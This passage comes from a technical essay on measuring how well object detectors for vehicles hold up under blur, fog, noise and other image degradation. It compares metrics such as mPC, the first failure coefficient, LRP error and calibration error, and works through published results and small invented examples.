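| 0 (colour training only) | 71.2 | 41.0 | 47.5 | 33.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 93.9 | 75.8 | 50.6 | 67.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.5 | 96.1 | 75.1 | 10.6 | 66.0 | 85.1 |
| 1 (fine-tuned only) | 93.7 | 56.4 | 0.0 | 13.5 | 87.7 |

The fine-tuned detector has a higher mPC than the one trained only on colour images (56.4 against 41.0), but its AP is zero at low contrast. It also does worse than the colour-only detector in snow, fog and excess brightness. A reader who saw only the clean score and mPC would conclude that fine-tuning helps in all conditions.

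The two averaged networks are even closer to the invented example. Their mPC differs by less than one point, but under reduced contrast one has an AP of 50.6 and the other 10.6. Medeiros and colleagues recommend equal shares by default, which gives the network that scores 10.6, though they also suggest tuning the share for users who care about a particular corruption. Low contrast is an ordinary condition for an infrared camera, which records heat, because on a hot day the background can be about as warm as a person.

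The failure doesn't appear in the FLIR-C results, where the fine-tuned Faster R-CNN had 75.5 AP under reduced contrast and 77.6 on clean images. Since FLIR-C stops at level 2, a stronger loss of contrast might still cause the failure there. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether it would.

A report can avoid most of these problems by giving the result for the worst corruption alongside the average, or by giving the full table of 75 values. Michaelis and colleagues plot each corruption separately in an appendix, but other papers usually copy the average.

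### Scores on COCO-C since then

More recent results come from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, who tested seven standard detectors on COCO-C before and after a change to the training method. Early in training, their method looks for the parts of the network's first stage whose responses change least when an image is degraded. It keeps these and replaces the rest with altered copies of them, for example with the filter weights flipped. Five of the seven detectors show the range of results, with rPC calculated here from the published scores:

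| Detector | Clean AP | COCO-C AP | rPC | Clean AP, new method | COCO-C AP, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.6 | 17.5 | 46.5% | 37.2 | 18.2 |
| RetinaNet | 36.3 | 17.1 | 47.1% | 36.6 | 17.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40.5 | 18.9 | 46.7% | 40.5 | 19.5 |
| YOLOv5s | 39.8 | 19.9 | 50.0% | 39.1 | 22.1 |
| YOLOv8s | 46.1 | 25.5 | 55.3% | 45.0 | 27.0 |

The results follow the same pattern as in 2019. These detectors lose between 19 and 22 points with ordinary training, and Cascade R-CNN again has a higher mPC than RetinaNet but a lower rPC. The new method adds between 0.5 and 2.2 points on corrupted images, but both YOLO detectors, which are small and fast, lose some clean accuracy with it. Larger detectors may well do better.

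Faster R-CNN scores higher on clean images here than in 2019 (37.6 against 36.3) but lower on corrupted ones (17.5 against 18.2). Differences in training or software could explain this. The 0.7-point gap between the papers' corrupted scores is as large as the gain that Yang and colleagues report for this detector, so a gain of that size is meaningful only if the same group measured both versions in the same way.

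Becker and colleagues list several different datasets called COCO-C. These include the 2019 version, one by Oksuz, Joy and Dokania with a single corruption per image, and one by Liu and colleagues that replaces the standard corruptions with simulated camera damage. Two COCO-C scores are comparable only if they were computed on datasets built the same way.

Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, used the 2019 COCO-C benchmark, but only at severity 1. They tested OWL-ViT, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, which look for whatever objects a user names in a text query, and found that degraded images significantly affected all three. An average at severity 1 isn't an mPC and will normally show less degradation than one. The task was also easier because the query for each image listed the kinds of object present. The test therefore couldn't catch a detector reporting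 a dog in an empty street, which is one of the errors that matter most for a vehicle.

### COCO-Degradation

COCO-Degradation, a benchmark of 59 operators by Becker and colleagues, reports the loss of AP separately for each operator and level rather than as a single average, so a complete failure under one operator remains visible. Becker and colleagues checked the YOLOv10 results with YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector that doesn't need non-maximum suppression.

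Their most useful finding for vehicles is that the sixteen simulated camera and system failures cause some abrupt losses of performance that the standard corruptions don't reproduce well. A detector's mPC on the fifteen standard corruptions is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform when a sensor or cable fails. Becker and colleagues also observe that detectors sometimes remain fairly stable through all five levels of a corruption and then get much worse beyond level 5, so a good score at that level doesn't guarantee a safe margin.

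### The strength at which a detector first fails

A benchmark with five fixed levels can't locate the point at which a detector stops working. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, instead raise the strength of simulated bad weather until the detector fails, and propose the result as a measure to use alongside AP. For an image x and an effect such as fog, let φ(x,i) be the image with the effect at strength i, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum), and let M be the detector. The first failure coefficient is the lowest strength that changes the detector's output:

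$$\mathrm{FFC}(x)=\min\{\,i : M(\varphi(x,i))\not\approx M(x)\,\}$$

The output counts as unchanged if the class is the same and the new box overlaps the old one by more than a set amount. The average over all test images is the average first failure coefficient (AFFC), and higher is better. In the experiment, software raised the strength in steps of 2.5% on 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO:

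| Effect | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.700 | 0.611 | 0.590 | 0.542 |
| Rain | 0.621 | 0.402 | 0.394 | 0.404 |
| Snow | 0.365 | 0.151 | 0.193 | 0.125 |
| Brightening | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.165 |
| Darkening | 0.988 | 0.905 | 0.886 | 0.885 |
| Average of all seven effects | 0.719 | 0.435 | 0.430 | 0.396 |

The average also includes shadow and sun flare. Detectron2 is a software library that offers several detectors, including Faster R-CNN, so the Detectron2 column doesn't show which one was tested.

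By this measure, Faster R-CNN is far more robust than the two YOLO detectors. On COCO-C, Yang and colleagues found the opposite, with YOLOv5s and YOLOv8s keeping a larger share of their AP than Faster R-CNN. The two studies used different images, effects and trained networks, but their measures also differ. AP compares boxes with the ground truth, while the first failure coefficient compares them with the detector's own output on the clean image. A detector that misses a pedestrian in clear weather and still misses them in fog therefore doesn't count as failing, and one that never reported anything would get a perfect score. If added brightness helps a detector find someone it had missed, that could count as a failure.

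The table gives Faster R-CNN a coefficient of 1.000 for brightening, which means its output stayed the same in all 100 images even at full strength. Pettersen and Zhu take this as correct detection in every case, but only a comparison with hand-drawn boxes could show that.

The average is also a poor safety limit. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that Faster R-CNN becomes unreliable above 70% fog, because its average coefficient is 0.70. But the standard deviation is 0.184, so if the values follow a bell curve, half the images fail below 70% and about a sixth fail below 52%. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that a limit may need to account for the standard deviation. A low percentile would be safer, such as the strength at which 1% of images have failed, though estimating it would require far more than 100 images.

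Some of the low values for snow may come from the software that simulates it. The detectors' average confidence dropped sharply between no snow and the first step of 2.5%, then slowly recovered as the snow got stronger. Pettersen and Zhu attribute the drop to the simulation because all four detectors showed it. A measure that stops at the first failure would record the drop but not the recovery.

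### Which studies report an operating point?

None of the main scores in these studies gives a miss rate and a false-alarm rate at the same threshold:

| Study | Conditions tested | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Michaelis and colleagues | 15 corruptions, 5 severities | AP, averaged as mPC and rPC |
| Chhipa and colleagues | 15 corruptions, severity 1 | AP |
| Medeiros and colleagues | 14 corruptions, 1 severity per dataset | AP at an IoU of 0.5 |
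| Yang and colleagues | COCO-C | AP |
| Becker and colleagues | 59 operators, 5 levels | AP for each operator and level |
| Pettersen and Zhu | 7 effects, steps of 2.5% | strength at the first changed output |

The first failure coefficient comes closest, because a box disappears from the output when its score falls below the threshold in use. But the coefficient doesn't include the number of false alarms at that threshold, and a lower threshold could delay the loss of a box while letting in more false alarms.

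Becker and colleagues run their additional detectors with a threshold of 0.001, which suits AP but is far too low for use in a vehicle. Benchmark teams could use the same detections, sorted by confidence, to report the miss rate at, say, 0.1 false positives per image for every corruption and severity level. They would not need to rerun the detectors.

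## What does a single average-precision figure hide?

If blur halves a person detector's average precision (AP), the detector may have stopped finding half of the people. Or it may still find everyone but rank a false box ahead of each person, or find the same people with boxes that fit less well. An engineer would respond differently to each fault, but AP alone doesn't show which occurred.

### Equal AP from opposite errors

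Two detectors process four street images, each containing one pedestrian. Detector A finds two of the pedestrians and draws no other boxes. Detector B finds all four, but its boxes, sorted by confidence, alternate between false and true, starting with a false one.

| Detector | Boxes, highest score first | Precision at each pedestrian | All-point AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true, true | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
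| B | false, true, false, true, false, true, false, true | 1/2, 2/4, 3/6, 4/8 | 0.5 |

A vehicle that tolerates at most 0.1 false positives per image could use A, which finds two pedestrians without a false alarm. With B it would find nobody, because B's first box is false, and one false box in four images is 0.25 per image. A search-and-rescue team that checks every box by eye would prefer B, since A doesn't find the other two people at any threshold.

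Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, illustrate the problem with three invented detectors that all have an AP of 0.5 on the same photograph. The first finds half the objects with no false boxes, the second finds all of them but adds a near-duplicate of each, and the third is in between. AP also depends on the order of the boxes. If the second detector listed each true box just before a false one instead of just after it, the same eight boxes would give an AP of 0.71.

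Corruption can make a detector miss objects or raise false alarms, and a single AP figure doesn't show which happened. Suppose a detector finds all four pedestrians in clean images with no false alarms, so its AP is 1. If blur makes it miss two of them, its AP falls to 0.5. The AP also falls to 0.5 if noise instead adds a false box with a confidence score just above that of each true box. Filtering the boxes across several video frames might remove many of the false alarms, but it wouldn't bring back boxes that the detector never drew.

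### False boxes below every true one

All-point AP uses the precision at each true box, which depends only on the boxes ranked above it. Adding false boxes that score below every true one therefore doesn't change AP, however many there are.

Suppose 100 images contain one pedestrian each, and a detector finds 70 of them with no false alarms. Its AP is 0.70. If it also draws 100 false boxes that all score below the true ones, the AP is still 0.70. If those 100 boxes score above the true ones, its precision never exceeds 70/170 = 0.41, and the AP drops to 0.7 × 0.41 = 0.29. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) ran a similar simulation with 100 objects in *Hardware faults that matter*. They found that large numbers of low-scoring false boxes barely affected AP, while a few high-scoring ones could lower it sharply.

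Low-scoring false boxes do no harm as long as the threshold removes them. But suppose haze lowers the scores of 20 of the 70 pedestrians below those of the 100 false boxes. To keep detecting them, the user has to lower the threshold and accept one false positive per image. AP also falls, to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.58. A detector without the false boxes would still have an AP of 0.70 after the same fall in scores, so two detectors with identical AP on clean images can differ a lot in haze.

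Discarding low-scoring boxes can lower AP, because some of them are correct, while making a detector more useful. Oksuz and colleagues compared two versions of RetinaNet on 346 videos. One kept every box, and the other discarded boxes scoring below 0.5 and linked the rest from frame to frame. The version that kept every box had the higher AP, 61.9 against 54.4. However, at the best threshold for each class, both versions missed 42.4% of objects on average, and 14.2% of the second version's boxes were false, against 18.4% of the first's.

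### Faults concentrated in a few images

AP pools the boxes from all images, so it also hides how errors vary from image to image. Qutub and colleagues studied this with hardware faults, which damage the detector's memory rather than the image. Each time a detector processed an image, they flipped one random bit in either its stored weights or the intermediate values it computes (its "neurons").

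When they did this to the weights of YOLOv3 on KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car, AP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 89.4 to 34.4, but the detections changed in only 3.2% of the 1,000 images. Each affected image gained 59 false boxes on average, with scores close to 1. That puts roughly 1,900 false boxes near the top of the pooled list, where they lower the precision at true boxes from every other image. AP fell most for classes with few examples, which count as much as common classes in the average.

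Faster R-CNN showed the opposite problem. Faults in its intermediate values changed AP on KITTI by less than 0.1%, but 0.7% of the images had different error counts, and in those images the detector lost a third of its correct detections on average. If those images contain a typical number of objects, the loss is only about 0.2% of all correct detections. The small change in AP is therefore reasonable as an average, but it doesn't show that the losses are concentrated in a few images.

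As an alternative, Qutub and colleagues propose the image-wise vulnerability metric for object detection (IVMOD). Its main version is the share of images in which a fault silently changes the number of false positives or misses:

$$\mathrm{IVMOD}_{\mathrm{SDC}}=\frac{\text{images with a changed FP or FN count and no invalid values}}{\text{all images}}$$

SDC stands for silent data corruption. A second rate is the share of images in which the fault produces an infinite or undefined number, which software can detect. Across the detectors and datasets, the SDC rate was 0.4% to 1.8% for faults in intermediate values and 1.5% to 4.2% for faults in weights. These rates apply only once a bit has flipped, so they are not the failure rates of a vehicle in use.

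The metric depends on the threshold, which determines which boxes count, but not on how the boxes are ranked. It also treats any change as a failure, even if the fault helps the detector find someone it had missed. Blur or haze across whole images would probably change the counts in nearly every image, so the rate would be close to 100% for both good and bad detectors.

Qutub and colleagues therefore also report severity. After weight faults in YOLOv3 on KITTI, for example, false boxes covered an average of 81% of each affected image. They also tested permanent faults on a video sequence and found that about 3% of weight faults caused a false region that lasted for at least 10 of the 15 frames in a half-second window. For blur or haze, a tester could similarly count the images in which the detector misses anyone within braking distance.

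### The cost of a one-pixel shift

Looser boxes alone can lower COCO's AP, which averages over ten IoU levels, as the earlier blur example showed. *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* (Borji, 2022) measured this effect by taking Mask R-CNN's detections on the COCO validation images and moving each box a pixel or two in a random direction without changing its score.

| Measure | Loss after a 1-pixel shift | Loss after a 2-pixel shift |
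|---|---|---|
| COCO's AP | 8.4% | 20.1% |
| AP at IoU 0.5 | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| AP at IoU 0.75 | 9.6% | 25.4% |

Small objects account for much of the loss. A one-pixel shift cut COCO's AP by 23.1% for objects with an area under 32 × 32 pixels, compared with 1.4% for large objects. If a distant pedestrian's box is 8 pixels wide, a perfect prediction shifted one pixel sideways overlaps the true box in 7 columns out of 9. Its IoU is 0.78, which fails at four of COCO's ten IoU thresholds. For a nearby pedestrian 40 pixels wide, the same shift leaves an IoU of 0.951, which passes at all ten.

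Borji also used the hand-drawn boxes as detections. Moving them by one pixel cut AP by 23.8%, although every object still had a box. Mask R-CNN's AP fell less, probably because many of its boxes already failed the strictest overlap thresholds.

Borji didn't test blur, but blur could easily have the same effect because it spreads an object's edge over several pixels, which gives the detector less information about where the box should end. Conversely, better-fitting boxes alone could produce a gain as small as the 4% that Yang and colleagues' training method added to Faster R-CNN's AP on corrupted images.

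Reporting AP at an IoU of 0.5 next to COCO's AP helps separate the two effects. If only COCO's AP falls, the boxes have probably become looser. This works less well for distant people, because shifting the 8-pixel-wide box three pixels sideways leaves an IoU of 0.45. The evaluator would then count a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector found the person.

### The localisation-recall-precision error

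The 2018 paper by Oksuz and colleagues introduced a measure that keeps box fit, false alarms and misses apart. The localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error applies to the boxes that remain at one score threshold:

$$\mathrm{LRP}=\frac{1}{TP+FP+FN}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{TP}\frac{1-\mathrm{IoU}_i}{1-\tau}+FP+FN\right)$$

Here τ is the required IoU, normally 0.5, and IoUᵢ is the overlap between the i-th true box and its object. Each false positive and each miss adds 1 to the sum in brackets. A true box adds 0 if it fits perfectly and almost 1 if it barely passes the overlap test. The result lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

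The error has three components:

- localisation: the average of 1 − IoU over the true boxes
- false positives: 1 − precision
- misses: the miss rate

To choose a threshold for a class, an evaluator computes the LRP error at the score of every box and picks the score with the lowest error. That lowest error is called the optimal LRP error.

In the earlier example with five pedestrians, if every true box has an IoU of 0.8 with its pedestrian, each adds 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. On the clean images, a threshold of 0.50 leaves four true boxes, two false ones and one miss, so the error is (1.6 + 2 + 1)/7 = 0.66. No other threshold gives a lower error.

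| Images | Selected threshold | LRP error | Localisation | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Blurred, IoU still 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Blurred, IoU down to 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

AP at an IoU of 0.5 is 0.453 in both blurred cases. The components show that blur mostly adds misses and that the boxes in the last row also fit less well.

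The total LRP error can hide as much as AP does. Two detectors that draw perfectly fitting boxes can both have an optimal LRP error of 0.5, even though one detector's errors are all misses and the other's are all false alarms. Only the components show this difference, so a report should always include them.

Real detectors with equal AP also differ in their errors. In their later paper, Oksuz and colleagues compared two detectors, Faster R-CNN and ATSS, which both had an AP of 39.4 on COCO. Averaged over classes at the selected thresholds, 24.2% of Faster R-CNN's boxes were false, against 30.3% for ATSS, and Faster R-CNN missed 44.3% of the objects, against 46.6% for ATSS. ATSS's boxes fitted better, with an average IoU of 0.85 against 0.83. For a car that only needs to detect that a person is there, Faster R-CNN would probably be the better choice.

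ATSS was also very sensitive to the threshold. In the classes that Oksuz and colleagues plotted, it had no correct detections at thresholds above 0.75. An engineer could not tell this from its AP of 39.4, because AP includes the boxes that such a threshold would discard.

The threshold with the lowest LRP error isn't necessarily safe. At that threshold, a version of Faster R-CNN missed 27.7% of the people in COCO's photographs, and 11.1% of its person boxes were false. Many of those people are small or partly hidden, so the miss rate doesn't apply to road scenes. But LRP error counts a missed person and a false box as equally bad, which few vehicle makers would accept.

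Oksuz and colleagues offer a weighted version for users who disagree, and mention a missile detector that must not miss a target. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false positive, A's error rises from 0.5 to 20/22 = 0.91, while B's stays at 0.5. The user still has to choose the weight. Like precision, the false-positive component depends on how crowded the images are.

### Comparing detectors at their best thresholds

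In *Confidence Score*, Wenkel, Alhazmi and colleagues (2021) propose comparing detectors at the confidence threshold where each performs best. They tested nearly 60 trained detectors on the COCO validation images, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. COCO's AP fell for every detector as the threshold rose. AP therefore can't identify a good threshold, because it is always highest when no detections are discarded.

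The researchers used the probability-based detection quality (PDQ) to find the best threshold for each detector. PDQ falls with each missed object and each false positive. It also depends on how confidently the detector labels an object and how well the box covers the object's outline. For most detectors, PDQ had a clear peak, at thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. The DETR detectors peaked at 0.95, the highest threshold tested, so their true optimum may be higher.

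| Detector | COCO's AP, no threshold | Best threshold | PDQ | Found | False boxes | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D1 | 39.2 | 0.45 | 8.5 | 14,720 | 3,538 | 22,061 |
| YOLOv3 | 38.8 | 0.55 | 7.2 | 17,811 | 6,670 | 18,970 |
| DETR-R50-DC5 | 43.3 | 0.95 | 14.1 | 18,179 | 5,062 | 18,602 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.1 | 0.45 | 12.5 | 19,762 | 4,521 | 17,019 |

EfficientDet-D1 and YOLOv3 have almost the same AP, but at these thresholds YOLOv3 missed about 3,100 fewer objects and produced about 3,100 more false positives. Over 5,000 images, YOLOv3 averaged 1.3 false positives per image and EfficientDet-D1 averaged 0.7. Part of the difference may come from the thresholds rather than the detectors, since a higher threshold would give YOLOv3 fewer false positives and more misses. Comparing both detectors at the same number of false positives per image would show whether it does.

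PDQ can also mislead. It ranks DETR-R50-DC5 above EfficientDet-D7, although DETR missed more objects and produced more false boxes. DETR's advantage comes partly from its very high confidence scores, which may not help a vehicle. AP gives the more sensible order here. The best threshold and the resulting ranking depend on the score used to choose the threshold.

Even at their best thresholds, most of the larger detectors missed about as many objects as they found. Wenkel and colleagues warn that this could have severe consequences in some uses. They also describe COCO's AP as using eleven recall levels instead of 101 and not counting duplicate boxes as false, which conflicts with the description by Oksuz and colleagues. The conflict doesn't affect the counts in the table, which come from the PDQ evaluation.

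### How far does the case for AP reach?

AP suits research benchmarks. Researchers who publish a detector usually don't know who will use it or how many false alarms those users will accept. Any single threshold would suit some users better than others, whereas AP covers the whole range of recall. Oksuz and colleagues describe AP as a measure of a detector's overall capability, even though they propose a replacement for it. Readers can also compare AP across papers without knowing how each detector's scores are spread between 0 and 1.

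If one detector has higher precision than another at every recall, it also has the higher AP, and it is the better choice however misses are weighed against false alarms. Large differences in AP often reflect such an advantage. In Wenkel and colleagues' tests, the smallest YOLOv2 models had an AP of about 10, and the strongest YOLOv4 model had 55. At its best threshold, the YOLOv4 model found about three times as many objects with less than half as many false boxes. Smaller differences between two detectors are less conclusive because their precision-recall curves may cross.

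AP's independence from thresholds stops being an advantage once someone installs the detector, because the installed system needs a threshold. AP, which stays the same when all scores fall uniformly, neither helps to choose that threshold nor shows how the detector behaves at it.

AP values from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same software to compute them. Oksuz and colleagues evaluated three detectors on PASCAL VOC with two common programs and got AP values almost 3 points apart, such as 77.3 and 80.0 for RetinaNet. They attribute the gap to how each program computes the area under the curve. This may not fully explain it, since the exact and 101-point figures in the worked example differ by only 0.003. AP is also less certain for rare classes. For toasters, which have 17 examples in the COCO validation images, interpolation alone raised AP by 2.2 points on average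 and by 6.2 points for one detector.

A vehicle manufacturer usually has some idea of how serious each kind of error is. It may not be able to say how many needless stops one avoided collision is worth, but it will know that a false alarm every second is too many. Detector B finds more pedestrians than detector A only at 0.75 or more false positives per image, which at ten images a second means at least seven false boxes every second. The manufacturer can therefore choose A without knowing exactly how to weigh the two kinds of error, even though the detectors have the same AP.

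## What happens to a threshold set on clean images when the images degrade?

After choosing a detector, a manufacturer still has to set its threshold, usually on mostly clean images. When images later degrade, lowering the threshold can recover some of the people the detector misses without adding false alarms. AP on the degraded images reflects only the remaining misses, which can't be recovered this way.

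### When all scores fall together

Suppose a detector runs on ten clean images, each with one pedestrian. It scores the pedestrians 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and so on down to 0.50. It also draws one false box in each image, with a score of 0.48. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all ten pedestrians and removes all the false boxes.

Now suppose blur multiplies every score by 0.7, including those of the false boxes. The pedestrians' scores then range from 0.35 to 0.665, and the false boxes score 0.336.

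| Images | Threshold | Pedestrians found | False boxes kept | Recall | FPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Blurred | 0.50 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blurred | 0.35 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.35 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |

The blur doesn't change how the boxes rank by confidence score, so AP is 1 on both sets and the trade-off curves are identical. At the threshold set on clean images, the blur only moves the detector to a point on the curve with more misses. The user can't leave the threshold at 0.35 because, as the last row shows, that would admit a false alarm in every clean image.

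A corruption changes the curve itself if it reorders the boxes, removes some of them or shifts them until they fail the overlap test. Real corruptions probably do some of this and also lower the scores, but a tester can separate the two effects. Let r_c(t) and r_d(t) be the recall on clean and degraded images at threshold t, and let f be the number of false positives per image that t gives on clean images. R_d(f) is the best recall that any threshold gives on the degraded images with at most f false positives per image. Then

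$$r_c(t)-r_d(t)=\big[r_c(t)-R_d(f)\big]+\big[R_d(f)-r_d(t)\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss that remains after the user adjusts the threshold to restore the old false-alarm rate, so it measures how much the curve changed. The second measures the move along the curve. The brackets are 0 and 0.5 in the ten-image example. Both are 0.2 in the earlier four-image example, where recall at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

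The second bracket can also be negative. If noise adds many false boxes that score above t, the fixed threshold gives more than f false positives per image, and recall may stay higher than R_d(f). A tester who reported only recall at the fixed threshold would understate the damage, so testers need to report false positives per image as well.

### Clean and blurred images in one ranking

A tester who puts the ten clean and ten blurred images into a single test set gets an AP below 1. In the pooled ranking, sixteen pedestrians score above 0.48, ten of them in clean images and six in blurred ones. Next come the ten false boxes from the clean images, and then the last four blurred pedestrians. At the end of those four, 20 of 30 boxes are true, so

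$$AP_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{16\times 1+4\times 0.667}{20}=0.933$$

The pooled AP is lower because the same threshold must be used for both sets. It therefore reflects some of the trouble that a vehicle with one fixed threshold would have. However, it also depends on the share of blurred images, and it doesn't give the recall at any particular threshold.

mPC avoids this mixing, because it uses a separate AP for each corruption and severity. If every corruption multiplied all of a detector's scores by 0.7, its relative performance under corruption would be 100%, even though a vehicle with a fixed threshold of 0.5 might miss half the people.

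### Three ways to choose the threshold

The tester chooses one threshold on clean images, keeps it for every type of corruption, and reports the misses and false alarms for each type. This estimates how a vehicle would perform if nobody adjusted its detector to the weather. The images used to choose the threshold shouldn't include the test images or clean copies of them, because the threshold may then fit quirks of those scenes.

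The best threshold on clean images can differ between detectors. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) found that the LRP error on COCO was lowest near a threshold of 0.30 for ATSS and near 0.70 for Faster R-CNN. Both thresholds left about 6 boxes per image, close to the average of 7.3 labelled objects. Comparing the two detectors on blurred images at a shared threshold of 0.5 would partly measure how each detector's scores are distributed.

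After testing, the tester can use the labelled results for each corruption, such as level 3 fog, to pick the threshold that works best on it. In the ten-image example, this gives a recall of 1 on the blurred images instead of 0.5. This result estimates the most that better threshold selection could achieve, and the gap between it and the fixed-threshold result is the loss that a better threshold might recover.

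Choosing the best threshold for each corruption overestimates how well the detector will perform in use. It assumes that the vehicle knows the type and strength of the corruption, and it fits the threshold to the same images used for testing. Fitting to the test images is a bigger problem when the test set is small, because chance results on a few boxes can determine which threshold looks best. A table of optimal LRP errors, with a new optimum for each corruption, has both problems.

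The manufacturer can choose one threshold for clear weather and another for fog, using labelled images from each condition, and have the vehicle switch between them. Testing this setup estimates how well an adaptive system could perform, provided that the test includes the vehicle's mistakes in recognising fog. If the tester supplies the correct weather label for each image, the result overstates the detector's performance, though less than choosing thresholds after the test would.

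The recogniser's mistakes affect both error rates. Let t_c and t_d be the thresholds for clean and degraded images. If the recogniser overlooks a share m of degraded images and wrongly flags a share a of clean ones, then

$$\text{recall on degraded images}=(1-m)\,r_d(t_d)+m\,r_d(t_c)$$

$$\text{FPPI on clean images}=(1-a)\,F_c(t_c)+a\,F_c(t_d)$$

where F_c(t) is the number of false positives per clean image at threshold t. The formulas assume that the recogniser's mistakes are unrelated to how well the detector does on an image. In practice, it probably overlooks mild degradation more often, and that may do less harm.

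### What did clean-data thresholds and recalibration achieve?

Oksuz and colleagues tested the first of these methods on a large scale. They trained detectors on COCO for general use and on nuImages for driving, and chose a threshold for each class using clean validation images from the same datasets. They then applied these thresholds to 45,000 images from other datasets, Objects365 for general use and BDD100K, a set of road scenes, for driving. They also made three corrupted copies of each test image, at severities 1, 3 and 5, with one of the fifteen standard corruptions picked at random.

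This table gives the LRP error in percent, where lower is better:

| Use | Detector | Validation images | New dataset | New dataset, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Faster R-CNN | 59.5 | 74.9 | 84.4 |
| General | Deformable DETR | 55.9 | 72.3 | 81.9 |
| Driving | Faster R-CNN | 54.3 | 73.1 | 83.0 |
| Driving | ATSS | 53.2 | 71.5 | 81.5 |

Moving to a new dataset raised the LRP error by 15 to 19 points before any corruption, and corruption added about 10 more. The two increases aren't strictly comparable, because datasets differ in what their labellers mark and because the LRP error can't rise above 100. Even so, a threshold that works on held-out images from one camera and city may be poorly placed in another city, even in good weather.

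The total doesn't show whether the errors were misses or false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites a breakdown from the same study for Faster R-CNN on the uncorrupted BDD100K images. The detector missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its boxes were false. The required IoU was just 0.1, so loosely fitting boxes can't explain many of the misses. The threshold was evidently high for these images, but a single operating point can't show how many of the missed objects a lower threshold would have detected.

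Oksuz and colleagues also tried to repair the confidence scores. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how good its boxes turn out to be. They measure this with the localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE), which compares the average score of a group of boxes with the group's precision multiplied by the average IoU of its true boxes:

$$\mathrm{LaECE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{n_{cj}}{n_c}\,\big|\,\bar p_{cj}-\mathrm{precision}_{cj}\times\overline{\mathrm{IoU}}_{cj}\,\big|$$

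The sum runs over K classes and, within each class, over J = 25 equal ranges of the score. Class c has n_c boxes in total, of which n_cj fall in range j, with an average score of p̄_cj. If boxes with an average score of 0.8 have a precision of 0.7 and an average IoU of 0.8, the detector should have scored them at about 0.56, and the error for that range is 0.24.

To recalibrate, they fitted a straight line on the validation images that converts each raw score into an expected quality. For Faster R-CNN in general use, they then compared versions with and without each component:

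| Version | LRP error, uncorrupted | LRP error, corrupted | LaECE, uncorrupted | LaECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5, raw scores | 76.2 | 84.7 | 42.7 | 44.1 |
| Thresholds from validation images, raw scores | 74.8 | 84.7 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| Thresholds from validation images, recalibrated scores | 74.8 | 84.7 | 17.2 | 18.1 |

For this detector, choosing the thresholds on clean validation images lowered the LRP error by 1.4 points on uncorrupted images compared with a plain threshold of 0.5, but made no difference on corrupted images.

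Recalibration more than halved the calibration error on corrupted images but left the LRP error at 84.7. The LRP error depends on which boxes the detector keeps and how well they fit, and recalibration changes only the scores of those boxes. Better scores could still help later software in the vehicle, such as a tracker that gives more weight to reliable boxes.

The line fitted on clean images worked under corruption because Faster R-CNN was overconfident on both kinds of image, by a similar amount. It couldn't correct the score shift in the ten-image example, where blur makes the detector underconfident. Every box scored 0.48 on the clean images is false, so a calibrator fitted there would assign a low probability to the blurred pedestrians with raw scores between 0.35 and 0.46. A calibrator fitted on blurred images would correct this, but the vehicle would have to detect blur to use it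 at the right time. If a calibrator keeps the scores in order, a cutoff on its output selects the same boxes as some cutoff on the raw scores, so recalibrating for each weather condition is equivalent to giving each condition its own threshold.

A detector can also have a low calibration error and still miss many objects, because LaECE is calculated only from the boxes that the detector reports. A detector that finds one person with a perfect box and a score of 1, but misses 99 others, has a calibration error of zero. A milder version of this occurred on the driving images, where the recalibrated Faster R-CNN's LaECE improved from 9.5 on uncorrupted images to 7.2 on corrupted ones, while its LRP error worsened from 73.1 to 83.0.

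### Fitting the calibrator on the wrong images

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, show how much a calibrator depends on the images used to fit it. They worked with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from raw scores to corrected ones that may rise or stay level but never fall. Their measure in this test is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which compares scores with precision alone and ignores box fit. For Deformable DETR on COCO test images, they report:

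| Calibration | D-ECE | AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on Objects365 | 14.2 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on COCO | 1.3 | 44.1 |

Using the calibrator from the other dataset was worse than using none, while the one from matching images removed nearly all the error. AP was the same for all three options. This case involves a change of dataset rather than blur or noise, but it gives good reason to distrust scores corrected on clean daytime images and then used in fog.

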